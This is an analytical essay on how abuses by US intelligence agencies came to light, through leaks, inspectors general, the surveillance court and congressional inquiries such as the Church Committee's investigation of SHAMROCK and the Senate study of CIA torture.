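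Prosecutions have continued under Trump. In April 2025 Gabbard announced that she had referred suspected leakers to the Justice Department. That June a judge sentenced Asif Rahman, a former CIA analyst, to 37 months for disclosing documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, a leak that exposed no American abuse. In January 2026 a grand jury indicted Aurelio Perez-Lugones, the contractor whose case had led the FBI to search Hannah Natanson's home, for keeping classified information and passing it on.

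Most leakers still face no charges. The legal scholar David Pozen argues that senior officials prefer this, because if they punished every real leak, everyone would know that the unpunished ones were planted. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *Creaky Leviathan* (2013), doubts that officials have so much choice. He argues that leakers would turn to foreign publishers if prosecutors pursued reporters harder, and that the press and advocacy groups make any crackdown difficult. Under either explanation, an official who leaks on the agency's behalf benefits more from this tolerance than a junior employee who embarrasses the whole agency.

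### The case against leaks

Officials say leaks do serious damage. A Defense Intelligence Agency assessment called the scope of what Snowden had compromised "staggering", and in 2016 the House intelligence committee reported that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Such claims deserve some suspicion. After military leaders warned that Manning's disclosures could cost lives, the Pentagon would not repeat the claim when a Senate committee asked for a formal assessment. In his review, Benkler found only one press leak that risked immediate military harm. In that case, a naval officer gave a reporter information from decoded Japanese messages in 1942, but the Japanese never noticed.

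Sagar objects that outsiders cannot judge how much harm a leak has done. A spy service that learns from a leak how to hide its plans will not announce it, and the American government usually has good reason to keep the damage secret too. He is right that a lack of visible harm is weak evidence that a leak was harmless. But officials' claims of harm also need support, because the officials who can see the evidence are often the ones the leak embarrassed.

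The size of recent leaks makes the problem worse. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, knew his subject and chose a specific set of documents. Kwoka contrasts him with Manning and Snowden, whose "deluge leaks" contained vast numbers of records they may not have read. Someone who has not read a document cannot judge what harm releasing it will do. Snowden left much of that judgment to journalists, which reduced the risk of careless publication but gave the decision to unelected people.

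The harder objection is that nobody had elected Snowden to make that decision either. In a democracy, voters choose the people who decide what to keep secret, and a leaker overrules them on his own authority. Benkler values leakers because their consciences work independently of an agency's habits, but an independent conscience can still be mistaken. An employee who wrongly believes a lawful program is criminal may leak with the same conviction as Tamm.

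The objection has less force against Tamm, because the White House had hidden the program he exposed from nearly all the elected officials responsible for overseeing it. Snowden exposed a phone records program that judges had approved and Congress had repeatedly renewed. His defenders can answer that most legislators did not understand what they were renewing, and that Congress changed its mind once the public knew. But that answer does not apply to his disclosures about how the NSA breaks into particular foreign computers, which even Benkler finds the hardest to defend.

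Sagar would judge each disclosure separately, praising the leaker if it reveals serious wrongdoing and criticizing or punishing the leaker if it does not. By that standard, Snowden was right to release the Verizon order and wrong to release many of the files on foreign targets. A would-be leaker has to make the same judgment beforehand, often with access to only one compartment and no one to ask for advice.

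## Inspectors general, compliance offices and the surveillance court

The large agencies have inspectors general, compliance staff and lawyers whose job includes hearing from employees who suspect an abuse. Some of them also look for violations without waiting for a complaint. Since 2001, these officials have found several abuses before any reporter, litigant or leaker did.

### How overseers find out

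Inspectors general can read almost anything in their agencies, including documents that the government could withhold from a court by claiming the state-secrets privilege. Sinnar (2012), in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*, considers this access a major advantage over judges. Inspectors general can use it to audit samples of files or to conduct investigations, which often start with an employee's complaint.

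To check compliance, the NSA automatically logs analysts' searches and has other staff review the logs. Analysts must also report their own mistakes. At a 2015 Brennan Center conference, Elizabeth Goitein, who helped run the center's national security program, counted at least twelve executive branch offices that oversaw the NSA's surveillance.

The surveillance court has no investigators, so its judges depend on what the government tells them. The court's rules require the government to correct false statements and to report any breach of an order. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division write many of these corrections and reports, based partly on their own inspections of agency records. The same division argues the agencies' cases before the court.

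### National security letters and exigent letters

A national security letter is a demand for customer records that the FBI can send to a phone company, bank or internet provider without a judge's approval. The FBI can use one to get a list of the numbers someone called, but not what was said on the calls. The recipient is usually forbidden to tell anyone about the letter. In 2001, the Patriot Act made these letters much easier to issue.

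When Congress renewed the act in March 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to audit the letters. Four months earlier the *Washington Post* had reported that the FBI was issuing more than 30,000 a year, which may have helped the audit's supporters.

Fine's staff examined 77 case files in four field offices, containing 293 letters from 2003 to 2005. They found 22 unreported possible violations in 17 of the files. Some began when a company sent records the FBI had not asked for. In 60 percent of the files, agents had broken at least one of the FBI's internal rules on the letters. The error rate in four offices is not a reliable estimate for all 56. But agents across the whole bureau had reported only 26 possible violations in those three years, out of more than 140,000 requests for records, so the FBI's self-reporting was clearly missing most of the errors.

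The auditors also came across 739 "exigent letters", in which a headquarters unit asked three phone companies for records immediately, citing an emergency and usually promising that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency, and nobody had requested a subpoena. FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 but didn't stop it. According to Sinnar, use of the letters dropped sharply once people knew that the inspector general was investigating, and the FBI banned them after the inspector general published his findings in March 2007.

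Fine's second report on the practice, in January 2010, described even looser arrangements, in which phone company employees worked inside the FBI's offices and agents asked them for records by email, in conversation or on sticky notes. In one leak investigation, agents had improperly obtained the phone records of reporters at the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

It is hard to see who besides the inspector general would have exposed the exigent letters. The phone companies had no reason to admit that they had sidestepped privacy laws, and their customers did not know. Sinnar points out in *Protecting rights from within* that advocacy groups had sued for figures on the use of national security letters and lost, and that the FBI had "significantly understated" the number to Congress.

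The count lists the inspector general as both the first to discover the exigent letters and the one who disclosed them to the public, with a lag of four years. A reader who considers the FBI's lawyers independent enough could credit them with the discovery instead. Either way, the public learned of the letters from an official report. The public did not learn of the MKUltra tests that way after the CIA's inspector general questioned them in 1963.

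### The CIA's interrogation review

John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, learned of the agency's secret detention program in November 2002, when the head of operations told him about it. The CIA had captured its first important prisoner eight months earlier and had already briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees. The head of operations also reported an incident that censors blacked out in the version of Helgerson's report released in 2009. It was almost certainly the death of Gul Rahman, who had apparently frozen to death in a CIA jail in Afghanistan that month.

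In January 2003 the operations chief reported further allegations, this time about the treatment of another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Officers newly arrived at the site had heard about it and told headquarters. Other employees told the inspector general's office they feared the agency was violating human rights. Helgerson opened a review that month. His team collected more than 38,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 100 people, including the director, according to the CIA Inspector General's *Procedures and Resources*, an appendix to the review.

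The Justice Department had approved ten harsh interrogation methods in August 2002. The CIA Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) describes several others that the department had not approved. A CIA officer who was not trained as an interrogator cocked an unloaded pistol near al-Nashiri's head and ran a power drill while al-Nashiri stood naked and hooded. Officers at another site staged mock executions. In one, guards led a prisoner past a man lying on the ground as if he had been shot.

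The review also covers waterboarding, an approved method in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face until he feels he is drowning. The CIA had videotaped some sessions. A lawyer from its general counsel's office watched the tapes in late 2002 and reported that the interrogators had followed the Justice Department's guidance. Helgerson's staff watched the same tapes in May 2003 and disagreed. They counted 83 applications of water and saw interrogators pouring large volumes continuously, although the approved technique called for small amounts. One interrogator acknowledged the difference and explained that the CIA's version was "for real".

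The lawyer's office, unlike Helgerson's, had helped negotiate the legal limits, which may be why they saw different things on the tapes. The CIA Inspector General's staff also found eleven blank tapes and a 21-hour gap in the recordings, during which two waterboard sessions took place. CIA officers destroyed the tapes in 2005, so the inspectors' description of them is now important evidence.

Helgerson mostly compared what interrogators had done with what the Justice Department had allowed. By that standard, the department could excuse a violation by expanding what it allowed. According to the CIA's general counsel, the attorney general heard that interrogators had used the waterboard 119 times on one man, and replied that this was well within the department's approval. But the inspectors also looked beyond the rules and warned that the program exposed the agency to "potentially serious long-term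 political and legal challenges".

The review reportedly helped persuade the Justice Department to withdraw its legal support for the harsh methods in 2004, though new leaders there later approved such methods again. In 2007 the CIA began investigating Helgerson's own office. The investigation ended with the appointment of a "quality control" officer inside the office and an ombudsman to hear complaints against the inspector general.

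Helgerson finished the review in May 2004, and the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, a panel of outside advisers, had a copy within days. The CIA released it to the public on 24 August 2009 in the ACLU's lawsuit, according to a CUNY archive of the litigation papers. *Newsweek* had reported the gun and the drill three days earlier. The count lists the inspector general as the first to discover the unapproved methods, with a note that the operations chief told him, and the lawsuit as what revealed them, seven years after they began.

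### What the NSA told the surveillance court

Starting in 2006, the surveillance court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the main condition that analysts search them only for numbers they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned that the NSA was also checking each day's new records against an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that test. The lawyers notified the court within a week.

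Judge Reggie Walton found that the NSA had described the list inaccurately to the court since 2006. He wrote that a critical part of the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively", and for several months he made the agency ask the court's permission before most searches. The NSA explained that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system. That may well be true, and if so, no employee could have blown the whistle on the whole problem.

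The second disclosure concerned Section 702, the 2008 provision that lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages by compelling American companies to help. In May 2011 the government told the court that the NSA sometimes picked up whole bundles of messages because one of them mentioned a target. Judge John Bates wanted to know how many of the other messages in those bundles were between people inside the United States. NSA staff examined a sample of about 50,000 intercepts by hand, and from the results Bates estimated that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year.

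In October 2011 Bates ruled that the NSA's procedures for handling these bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted substantially misrepresenting the scope of a major collection program. The NSA tightened the procedures within weeks and later deleted the older data.

Goitein credited internal oversight with catching violations in three major NSA programs, but said the violations were widespread and had gone on for years before the government detected them. The public did not learn of the surveillance court's two rulings until later. In 2012 Senator Wyden got officials to declassify a statement that the court had once found some collection unconstitutional, but the statement gave no details. The government released the opinions in August and September 2013, after Snowden's leak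 and under pressure from FOIA lawsuits. Formal oversight found the violations first in both cases, but they might still be secret without the leak.

### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

When the NSA collects its foreign targets' messages, it also collects messages that Americans send them. The FBI receives part of this material and may search it for an American's name without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Justice Department lawyers check samples of the searches and report improper ones to the surveillance court.

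An opinion published in 2019 described a 2017 FBI search that used identifiers for about 70,000 people with access to the bureau's buildings. An opinion by Judge Rudolph Contreras, released in May 2023, discussed reviews that had found more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested during the racial-justice protests of 2020, run about 23,000 searches in connection with the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and run a single batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The reviewers thought only eight of the terms in the donor search met the standard.

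The FBI changed its systems so that staff no longer searched Section 702 data by default, and it required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from roughly three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, according to government figures. Contreras found that compliance had improved.

The public learned of the first of these searches about two years after it happened, which is fast compared with other cases. One reason is the disclosure rule that Congress adopted in 2015 in response to Snowden's leaks.

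### Known programs and unknown ones

In all these cases the overseers already knew about the larger program and had a written rule to check it against. That fits a common suspicion that such bodies catch employees breaking the rules of an approved program, but seldom discover a program nobody has told them about or say that officials had no right to approve one.

The NSA's warrantless surveillance after 2001 supports the suspicion. The agency's inspector general learned of it only in August 2002, ten months after it began. He could then check whether the NSA was obeying the president's order, but when he asked in late 2003 to read the legal opinion behind it, the vice president's lawyer refused. In 2006, after the press had exposed the program, the Justice Department's ethics office tried to investigate the lawyers who had approved it, but had to stop because President Bush denied its staff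 the necessary clearances.

In 2008 Congress ordered a joint review by five inspectors general, from the NSA, the CIA, the Justice and Defense departments and the office of the director of national intelligence. They published an unclassified version of their report in July 2009, three and a half years after the *New York Times* article. The report is a valuable history of the abuse, but others had already found it. The inspectors interviewed about 200 people, though several of the most important witnesses, including John Yoo and John Ashcroft, declined. They criticized the decision to let Yoo work on the legal opinions alone, and found that most officials had trouble naming a success to which the program had directly contributed. They did not rule on whether the program was legal.

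Defenders of inspectors general sometimes overstate what they have achieved. War on the Rocks' *An Attack on Inspector General Signals Something Much Bigger* cites the CIA's Operation CHAOS as an abuse of the kind inspectors general have "uncovered and corrected", but the CIA kept its inspectors out of the CHAOS files during a 1969 inspection. In 1972 the inspectors passed on overseas officers' worries about the program, and the agency narrowed it but kept it running into 1974.

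Some evidence points the other way. The exigent letters were an unauthorized practice, and Fine's auditors found them while looking for something else. Bates rejected rules that officials had approved and his own court had accepted. In 2003 Fine also criticized the detention of hundreds of immigrants after the September 11 attacks, although the Justice Department's lawyers considered it lawful and the courts had not yet ruled. This directly challenged a policy, but the detentions were already public.

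Overseers can find unauthorized conduct inside a program they have access to, and they occasionally reject what officials have approved. None of these cases shows them discovering a whole program that the White House or an agency's leaders wanted to hide from them. The published record could make oversight look weaker or stronger than it is, because it omits violations that agencies quietly stopped and any secret programs that every inspector missed.

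The government also tends to respond to a finding by changing the rule. After the FBI banned exigent letters, it asserted a new legal basis for asking phone companies to hand over records voluntarily. Sinnar noted in 2012 that Congress had not acted on Fine's request to control that power.

### Scholars' views

In *Protecting Rights from Within*, Sinnar examined five inspector general reviews, including those on the national security letters and the CIA's interrogations. She found that the best of them exposed violations that courts could not reach. But even those brought no remedy for most victims, no consequences for senior officials and no significant new limits on what agencies could do. Inspectors general can only recommend changes, and Sinnar thinks this weakness almost certainly makes them freer to criticize. She studied only cases in which a review took place, so her findings cannot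 show how often inspectors miss an abuse.

Sinnar's later article, *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015), compared an inspector general with two other internal bodies. One, a civil rights office, had struggled for influence under several administrations. The other, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, had overcome years of presidential neglect thanks to the Snowden controversy, so its success also depended on a leak.

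Margo Schlanger, a law professor who had run the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, studied the NSA's compliance system in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015). The agency had greatly expanded that system after the violations of 2009. Schlanger took the system seriously, but she argued that lawyers and compliance staff ask whether surveillance is legal, while hardly anyone has the job of asking whether it is worth the loss of privacy. If she is right, a better compliance office might have caught the alert list in 2006, but it would have had no reason to object to collecting everyone's phone records.

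Jack Goldsmith, who had challenged the NSA program from inside the Justice Department in 2004, was more optimistic. *Power and Constraint* (2012) argued that inspectors general, agency lawyers, judges, reporters and human rights groups had made the presidency more accountable after September 11, each using what the others had found. The CIA's interrogation review fits his account well. Employees complained, the inspector general investigated, the ACLU forced the review's release, and Attorney General Eric Holder said that reading it helped persuade him to reopen criminal investigations. Those investigations ended in 2012 without charges.

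Benkler described formal oversight as "highly imperfect" and thought leaks had to make up for its failures. He and Goldsmith disagree less than it seems, because Goldsmith counted the press as part of the oversight system. Without leaks and the press, official oversight has a mixed record. It worked well with the exigent letters, but no official overseer told the public about the bulk phone records program.

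### Losses since January 2025

Goldsmith now has less reason for optimism. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a post in Executive Functions, the newsletter he writes with former White House counsel Bob Bauer, reports that the Senate has confirmed eight of President Trump's nominees for inspector general, including those for the CIA and the intelligence community. Most of the eight have ties to the administration. The administration has also restricted hiring and funding, and inspectors general have fallen far behind on their routine work. Such work can uncover abuses, as when Fine's staff found the exigent letters during an audit.

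Some inquiries never start. The Defense Department's new inspector general froze his staff's proposal to examine how the military chose targets in its strikes on boats suspected of carrying cocaine. He said he wanted to consult the department's leaders first. The Justice Department inspector general's office declined to investigate whether firings at the FBI were political, partly because it had limited resources.

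A 2022 law, however, made it harder for a president to fill an inspector general vacancy temporarily with an ally, so career officials run most of the offices that lack a confirmed head. One of them, then the acting inspector general at the Defense Department, completed a very critical report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal. The Senate Armed Services Committee's Republican and Democratic leaders had asked for the report, which probably protected the acting inspector general.

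The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump fired its three Democratic members. A judge ruled the firings unlawful that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Without a quorum, the board cannot start new investigations. It had mostly studied programs that were already public, so its loss probably harms public understanding more than the discovery of unknown abuses. In May 2025, the FBI closed its Office of Internal Auditing, which had checked for misuse of surveillance. That closure may hurt detection more, because those auditors worked inside the bureau.

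Congress was due to renew Section 702 in April 2026. *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 17 April the House rejected a five-year extension with some changes, then blocked an 18-month extension with none. Two short extensions followed. According to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), a later House bill would have required a written justification for every FBI search for an American and punished intentional misuse with up to five years in prison. The written justifications would have given auditors a better record to check. The prison terms could have backfired, because the court relies on agencies to report their own violations and fear of prison might discourage staff from admitting to them. The Senate did not take up the bill.

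The law expired in June. Existing court orders let the NSA continue collecting until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The duty to report violations should last as long as the orders do. If the agencies later collected similar messages overseas on the president's authority alone, the court would not review that collection.

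Renewal deadlines have helped to uncover abuses. Congress ordered the audit of national security letters while renewing the Patriot Act, and the government released Contreras's opinion when it needed votes to extend Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 supporters of the program hoped to attach its renewal to the annual defense bill. Members who wanted new audits or disclosures in return for renewal would then have to hold up the whole defense bill to get them.

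## Congressional inquiry

A congressional committee can demand documents, question officials under oath and assign staff to one subject for months. It can find an abuse that no outsider has heard of, but more often it investigates one that a news story or an internal review has already pointed to, and works out who did what, to whom and on whose authority.

The Church Committee mostly investigated abuses that had already come to light, despite its reputation for discovering them. The Senate created it in response to Hersh's article, and burglars and a reporter had already exposed COINTELPRO. The abuse the committee has the best claim to have discovered is SHAMROCK, a program in which the NSA and its predecessors copied international telegrams for 30 years.

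### Searching without a lead

The committee assigned the NSA to Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer, and a colleague, Peter Fenn. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, a memoir he wrote while CIA inspector general, Snider (1999) recalled that they had little information to start with. Reporters had exposed the CIA and the FBI but had published nothing comparable about the NSA. When the two men asked the Congressional Research Service for everything on the public record, they got one paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate article from *Rolling Stone*.

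They then tried the Senate committees that approved the NSA's budget, Armed Services and Appropriations. Each had one staff member cleared for NSA information. Both committees had figures on spending and programs, but neither staff member knew of anything the agency had done that might worry an overseer. One explained that the NSA people "focus on foreign targets".

Next they found a handful of NSA retirees around Washington who were willing to talk, but the retirees' worst complaints were about the allocation of parking spaces and colleagues who cheated on their hours. None knew of any surveillance of Americans. Snider concluded that the agency was so compartmented that he would learn nothing unless he reached the right person, and he did not have an organization chart. The NSA's director, General Lew Allen, arranged briefings on the agency's work, but they gave the investigators nothing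 to investigate.

After weeks of this they had found nothing. Their failure is good evidence that police-patrol oversight of a secret agency is hard, even with the Senate's authority. A more experienced team might have done better, though, and Snider blamed the failure partly on their not knowing where to look.

### Two references in the family jewels

In May 1975 the Rockefeller Commission gave the committee its copy of the family jewels, the CIA employees' 1973 recollections of possible misconduct. According to the two passages that mentioned the NSA, the CIA had provided an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams, and had asked the NSA to monitor the communications of certain Americans in the antiwar movement.

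Snider asked the NSA about the New York office and waited for weeks. In July the committee sent written questions signed by Senator Church. The agency replied that the subject was too sensitive to brief anyone but Church and John Tower, the committee's senior Republican, and Snider could not get the two senators together. On 8 August the *New York Times* reported that the NSA was eavesdropping on most private international cables. Snider thought the leak had probably come from the committee's staff. The story ended the delay, because the NSA now wanted to give its side.

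The official who briefed Snider in early September confirmed that couriers brought copies of telegrams from New York to the NSA's headquarters every day. But he did not know how or when the program had begun, or who had approved it. He thought the only living person who would know was Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director from 1958 to 1974. Snider visited Tordella at home on a Sunday afternoon later that month, and Tordella talked into the early evening.

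SHAMROCK had grown out of wartime censorship. In August 1945 the Army persuaded three telegraph companies to keep handing over messages, and the NSA inherited the arrangement when President Truman created the agency in 1952. The original aim was to read foreign governments' telegrams, but two of the companies supplied nearly all their international traffic. In the early 1960s the companies began to store messages on magnetic tape, which let the NSA search electronically for telegrams containing a particular American's name. In the program's last years, NSA analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

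Many NSA employees knew that SHAMROCK existed, but only one manager at a time was responsible for it, and he reported directly to Tordella. One man held the job from 1952 to 1970. Tordella told Snider that he could go years without hearing anything about the program.

James Schlesinger, by then the defense secretary, ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975, the same month the committee received its lead. Snider asked the NSA's briefer whether the committee's interest was the reason, and the briefer replied, "Not really". A senior NSA official later told the committee that the program ended because the telegrams had become less useful and the risk of exposure had grown. As with COINTELPRO, fear of exposure may have helped end the program before any outsider understood it.

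### Publishing over the president's objection

The Ford administration refused to let anyone testify in public about SHAMROCK. But the Senate resolution that created the committee allowed it to release classified information by majority vote. President Ford telephoned members to ask them not to publish. Attorney General Edward Levi came in person to argue that publication, and especially naming the companies, would damage national security.

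Snider had privately recommended leaving out the companies' names. He believed they had cooperated out of patriotism, and he feared that exposing them would discourage others from cooperating. Frederick Schwarz, the committee's chief counsel, answered that the companies had owed their customers privacy. The committee voted, largely on party lines, to publish the names, and Church read the report aloud on 6 November 1975. Snider wrote in 1999 that he knew of no other time a congressional committee had voted to publish something the president said was classified.

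The companies' executives then faced a hostile House hearing, and customers sued. Snider wondered whether he had ruined the government's relations with private firms. He later decided that those relations had survived, with more lawyers and written agreements. The NSA's locked room at AT&T, which Mark Klein came across in 2003, suggests that they did survive.

### Documents that arrived late

The NSA had assured the committee that it had examined all its papers on SHAMROCK. In March 1976, when the final report was almost ready to print, the Defense Department called Snider to say a junior NSA employee had found a file. In April the department found nine more documents at the National Archives.

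The new papers contradicted what the companies had told him. Their witnesses had recalled no doubts about the arrangement, and the companies had found no records of it. But Army memoranda showed that in 1945 the companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part. The executives had gone ahead on condition that the attorney general would protect them. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal promised two of the companies that the government would not prosecute, but warned that he could not bind his successors.

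In June 1948 Forrestal's office told the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary committees about its position with the telegraph companies and asked for a change in the law. The Senate committee approved the amendment in closed session but let its chairman decide whether to send it to the floor. The Defense Department did not want an open debate, and the amendment died.

Snider found it suspicious that the papers had surfaced so late, but the committee was about to close and he had no time to find out why. An agency can easily outlast a temporary inquiry by producing its records slowly enough.

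It is debatable who discovered SHAMROCK. The two chairmen in 1948 seem to have heard about foreign governments' messages, but there is no evidence that anyone told them the companies were also handing over Americans' telegrams. The count therefore lists congressional inquiry in 1975 as the source of both first discovery and public disclosure, with a lag of 30 years and a note that the CIA's internal review supplied the lead. One could instead credit the Rockefeller Commission with first discovery, because CIA officials had told its staff about the New York office in March.

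In this count, the Church Committee and the Rockefeller Commission are official inquiries, separate from formal oversight. If every committee of Congress is considered formal oversight, then formal oversight gets the credit for exposing SHAMROCK.

### The MINARET watch list

Fenn followed up the reference to antiwar Americans. It led to the NSA's watch lists, the names and phrases that the agency used to select messages from the traffic it intercepted. A few Americans were on the lists by the early 1960s, mostly because of dealings with Cuba or possible threats to the president. In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA whether foreign governments were influencing American peace and "Black Power" groups, and other agencies began to send in names. The lists that followed included about 1,200 Americans over six years, and the FBI submitted roughly 950 of them.

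From 1969 the NSA ran this work under the code name MINARET. It left its name and the usual serial numbers off the reports it sent out, and kept those reports out of its regular files. The intercepted messages included talk of a peace concert and a correspondent's report from Southeast Asia to his magazine. The committee found no evidence that foreigners were giving the protesters significant support.

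MINARET had been over for more than a year when Congress learned of it. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in *Keith* that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups. The next year, prosecutors in a criminal case had to find out whether any agency had overheard the defendants. Henry Petersen, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, learned that the NSA had, under a program of which, he wrote, "we had no previous knowledge". The government dropped the charges to keep the program secret. Attorney General Elliot Richardson then told the NSA that the watch list was legally questionable, and the agency ended it that autumn.

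NSA's *The Time of Investigations*, an article by one of the agency's historians, credits General Allen, who became director in August 1973, with ending the watch list. By this account, he believed that it violated constitutional rights and acted after talking to the attorney general. But in his letters that October, Allen was still describing the collection of Americans' messages as "incidental and unintended". The Church Committee concluded that the *Keith* ruling and the fear of exposure in court had largely prompted the decision to end the watch list.

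Under the counting rule, a criminal prosecution led to the first discovery of MINARET, in 1973. Two earlier attorneys general had apparently seen a memorandum about the NSA's help with domestic intelligence, but it did not specifically mention watch lists. On 29 October 1975, eight years after the Army's request, Allen told the public about the program when he became the first NSA director to testify before Congress in open session.

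The Church Committee also corrected the Rockefeller Commission, an earlier official inquiry. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to suspected drug deals being arranged from a telephone booth in Grand Central Station. It decided that it could not legally tap public telephones, so the NSA intercepted calls between New York and South America instead, with help from the CIA for a few months. The Rockefeller Commission reported that CIA officials had told their staff not to gather information on Americans. But the Church Committee found a CIA memorandum from November 1972 showing that the NSA had given the CIA American names and telephone numbers to listen for.

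The NSA officially stopped monitoring drug calls in June 1973. Two years later the committee received information that the agency was still listening to the same circuits. The NSA confirmed that it had kept monitoring some of them for foreign intelligence, and it stopped on 9 July 1975. The committee did not name its source. James Bamford, who later wrote several books about the NSA, has said that as a naval reservist he saw operators at a listening post in West Virginia eavesdropping on Americans. He said he telephoned the committee in the summer of 1975, after learning that the agency claimed to have stopped. His account fits the committee's, but the report does not confirm that he was the source.

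### Assassination plots and the letter to King

The committee also had leads for its best-known findings. In February 1975 CBS reported that President Ford feared the investigations would uncover CIA involvement in assassinations. In 1967 the CIA's inspector general had written a secret report on the plots against Fidel Castro. The committee combined that report with other records and sworn testimony, and found at least eight CIA plots to kill Castro between 1960 and 1965, some involving members of the Mafia. It also found a plan to poison Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese leader. It could not establish whether any president had ordered either man killed. Ford banned political assassination in 1976.

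Martin Luther King Jr. learned of the FBI's most notorious abuse about ten years before the committee investigated it. In November 1964 the bureau mailed him an anonymous letter with a tape made from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms. The letter said there was only one thing left for him to do and gave him 34 days to do it. King understood it as an attempt to make him kill himself, and Johnson's *The Spy Power, Technological Innovations, and the Human Dimensions of Intelligence* describes it the same way.

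King and his aides guessed that the FBI had sent the package but could not prove it without access to the bureau's records. The committee's investigators found a copy of the letter in the files of William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence work.

### Powers and staff

The Senate had voted 82 to 4 to create the committee. At its peak it employed 150 people, more than any intelligence committee had before or in the decade after. They interviewed some 800 witnesses and read 110,000 documents in about 16 months, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. Ford had promised Church and Tower that the White House would cooperate. He might well have refused if Watergate had not weakened the presidency.

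The staff also relied on the agencies' existing internal reports, such as the family jewels, which the U.S. Senate Historical Office describes as "roadmaps" for the investigators. Snider and Fenn had not known what to ask for because they had no such report.

The power to publish findings mattered as much as access to secret information. The House ran its own inquiry under Representative Otis Pike, but in January 1976 the full House voted to keep his final report secret until the president had cleared it. The public read much of it only because someone leaked it to the *Village Voice*.

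### Iran-Contra

A decade later, legislators had a lead and questioned the right people, who lied to them. In 1984 Congress had barred the intelligence agencies from supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Staff of the president's National Security Council, led by the Marine officer Oliver North, kept the rebels supplied through a private network they called the Enterprise.

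Newspapers began to report on North's activities in 1985, and members of Congress asked about them. According to Johnson, the organizers denied the network's existence in face-to-face meetings with leaders of both intelligence committees. In August 1986 North told members of the House committee that he had obeyed the ban, and the committee accepted his word.

On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the network's supply planes. Eugene Hasenfus, who survived the crash, told his captors that he believed he was working for the CIA. Officials assured Congress that the government had no connection to the flight. On 3 November a Lebanese magazine, *Al-Shiraa*, reported that the United States had been secretly selling arms to Iran, apparently after Iranian opponents of the deal tipped off the magazine. Three weeks later the attorney general announced that some of the proceeds had gone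 to the contras.

The count includes the affair because the CIA helped ship the arms and kept the sales from the intelligence committees. The arms sales came out after little more than a year, and the supply network after about two. The arms sales count as exposed by journalism. The supply network is harder to classify, since a foreign army exposed it by shooting down an aircraft.

A joint congressional committee then investigated and held televised hearings in 1987. To hear from North, one of the affair's main organizers, it promised that prosecutors would not use his testimony against him. The hearings gave the public a detailed account of the affair, but an appeals court later overturned North's convictions because what he had told Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

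By 1986, the two intelligence committees had existed for nearly ten years, with cleared staff and a legal right to know about covert action. Unlike Snider in early 1975, the House committee had a lead, but it took the word of the man it was asking about and did not insist on documents.

### The Senate study of CIA torture

In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed its interrogation tapes. The agency told the Senate intelligence committee that its written cables described the sessions adequately, and it let committee staff read them. The cables described much harsher treatment than the CIA had admitted in its briefings. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole interrogation program.

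By then reporters had revealed the secret prisons, President Bush had acknowledged them, and the CIA's inspector general had finished his 2004 review. Staff spent more than five years on the study and had access to over six million pages of CIA records. The full report ran to about 6,700 pages, and the committee published a summary of some 500 pages in December 2014.

The inquiry was valuable largely because the committee checked the CIA's claims against the agency's own records. It examined 20 cases in which the CIA had said that harsh interrogation produced important intelligence, and concluded that none of the claims held up. It also found that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The agency admitted some errors but maintained that the interrogations had produced useful intelligence.

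The committee depended on the CIA for access. Its staff had to read the records in a building the agency had leased, on computers it had supplied. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched files reserved for the Senate's investigators. Johnson also criticizes President Obama for withholding more than 10,000 pages.

The committee's Republicans had withdrawn from the study in 2009. Slick, a former CIA officer, writes in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (2018) that the committee could not agree on either the facts or the lessons, and he thinks well-informed people can still disagree about the program. Critics objected that the staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. This was partly because the Justice Department was criminally investigating some of them. The staff used the inspector general's earlier interviews instead.

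### Johnson's ten shocks

Loch Johnson, who served on the Church Committee's staff, thinks Congress pays little attention to the intelligence agencies until a scandal or failure forces it to, and most of these cases fit his theory. The University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight* reprinted his remark, made after the Snowden leaks, that "Congress tends to be a reactive institution." In his account, a shock leads to an investigation and then a period of closer monitoring, after which members turn to other things until the next shock.

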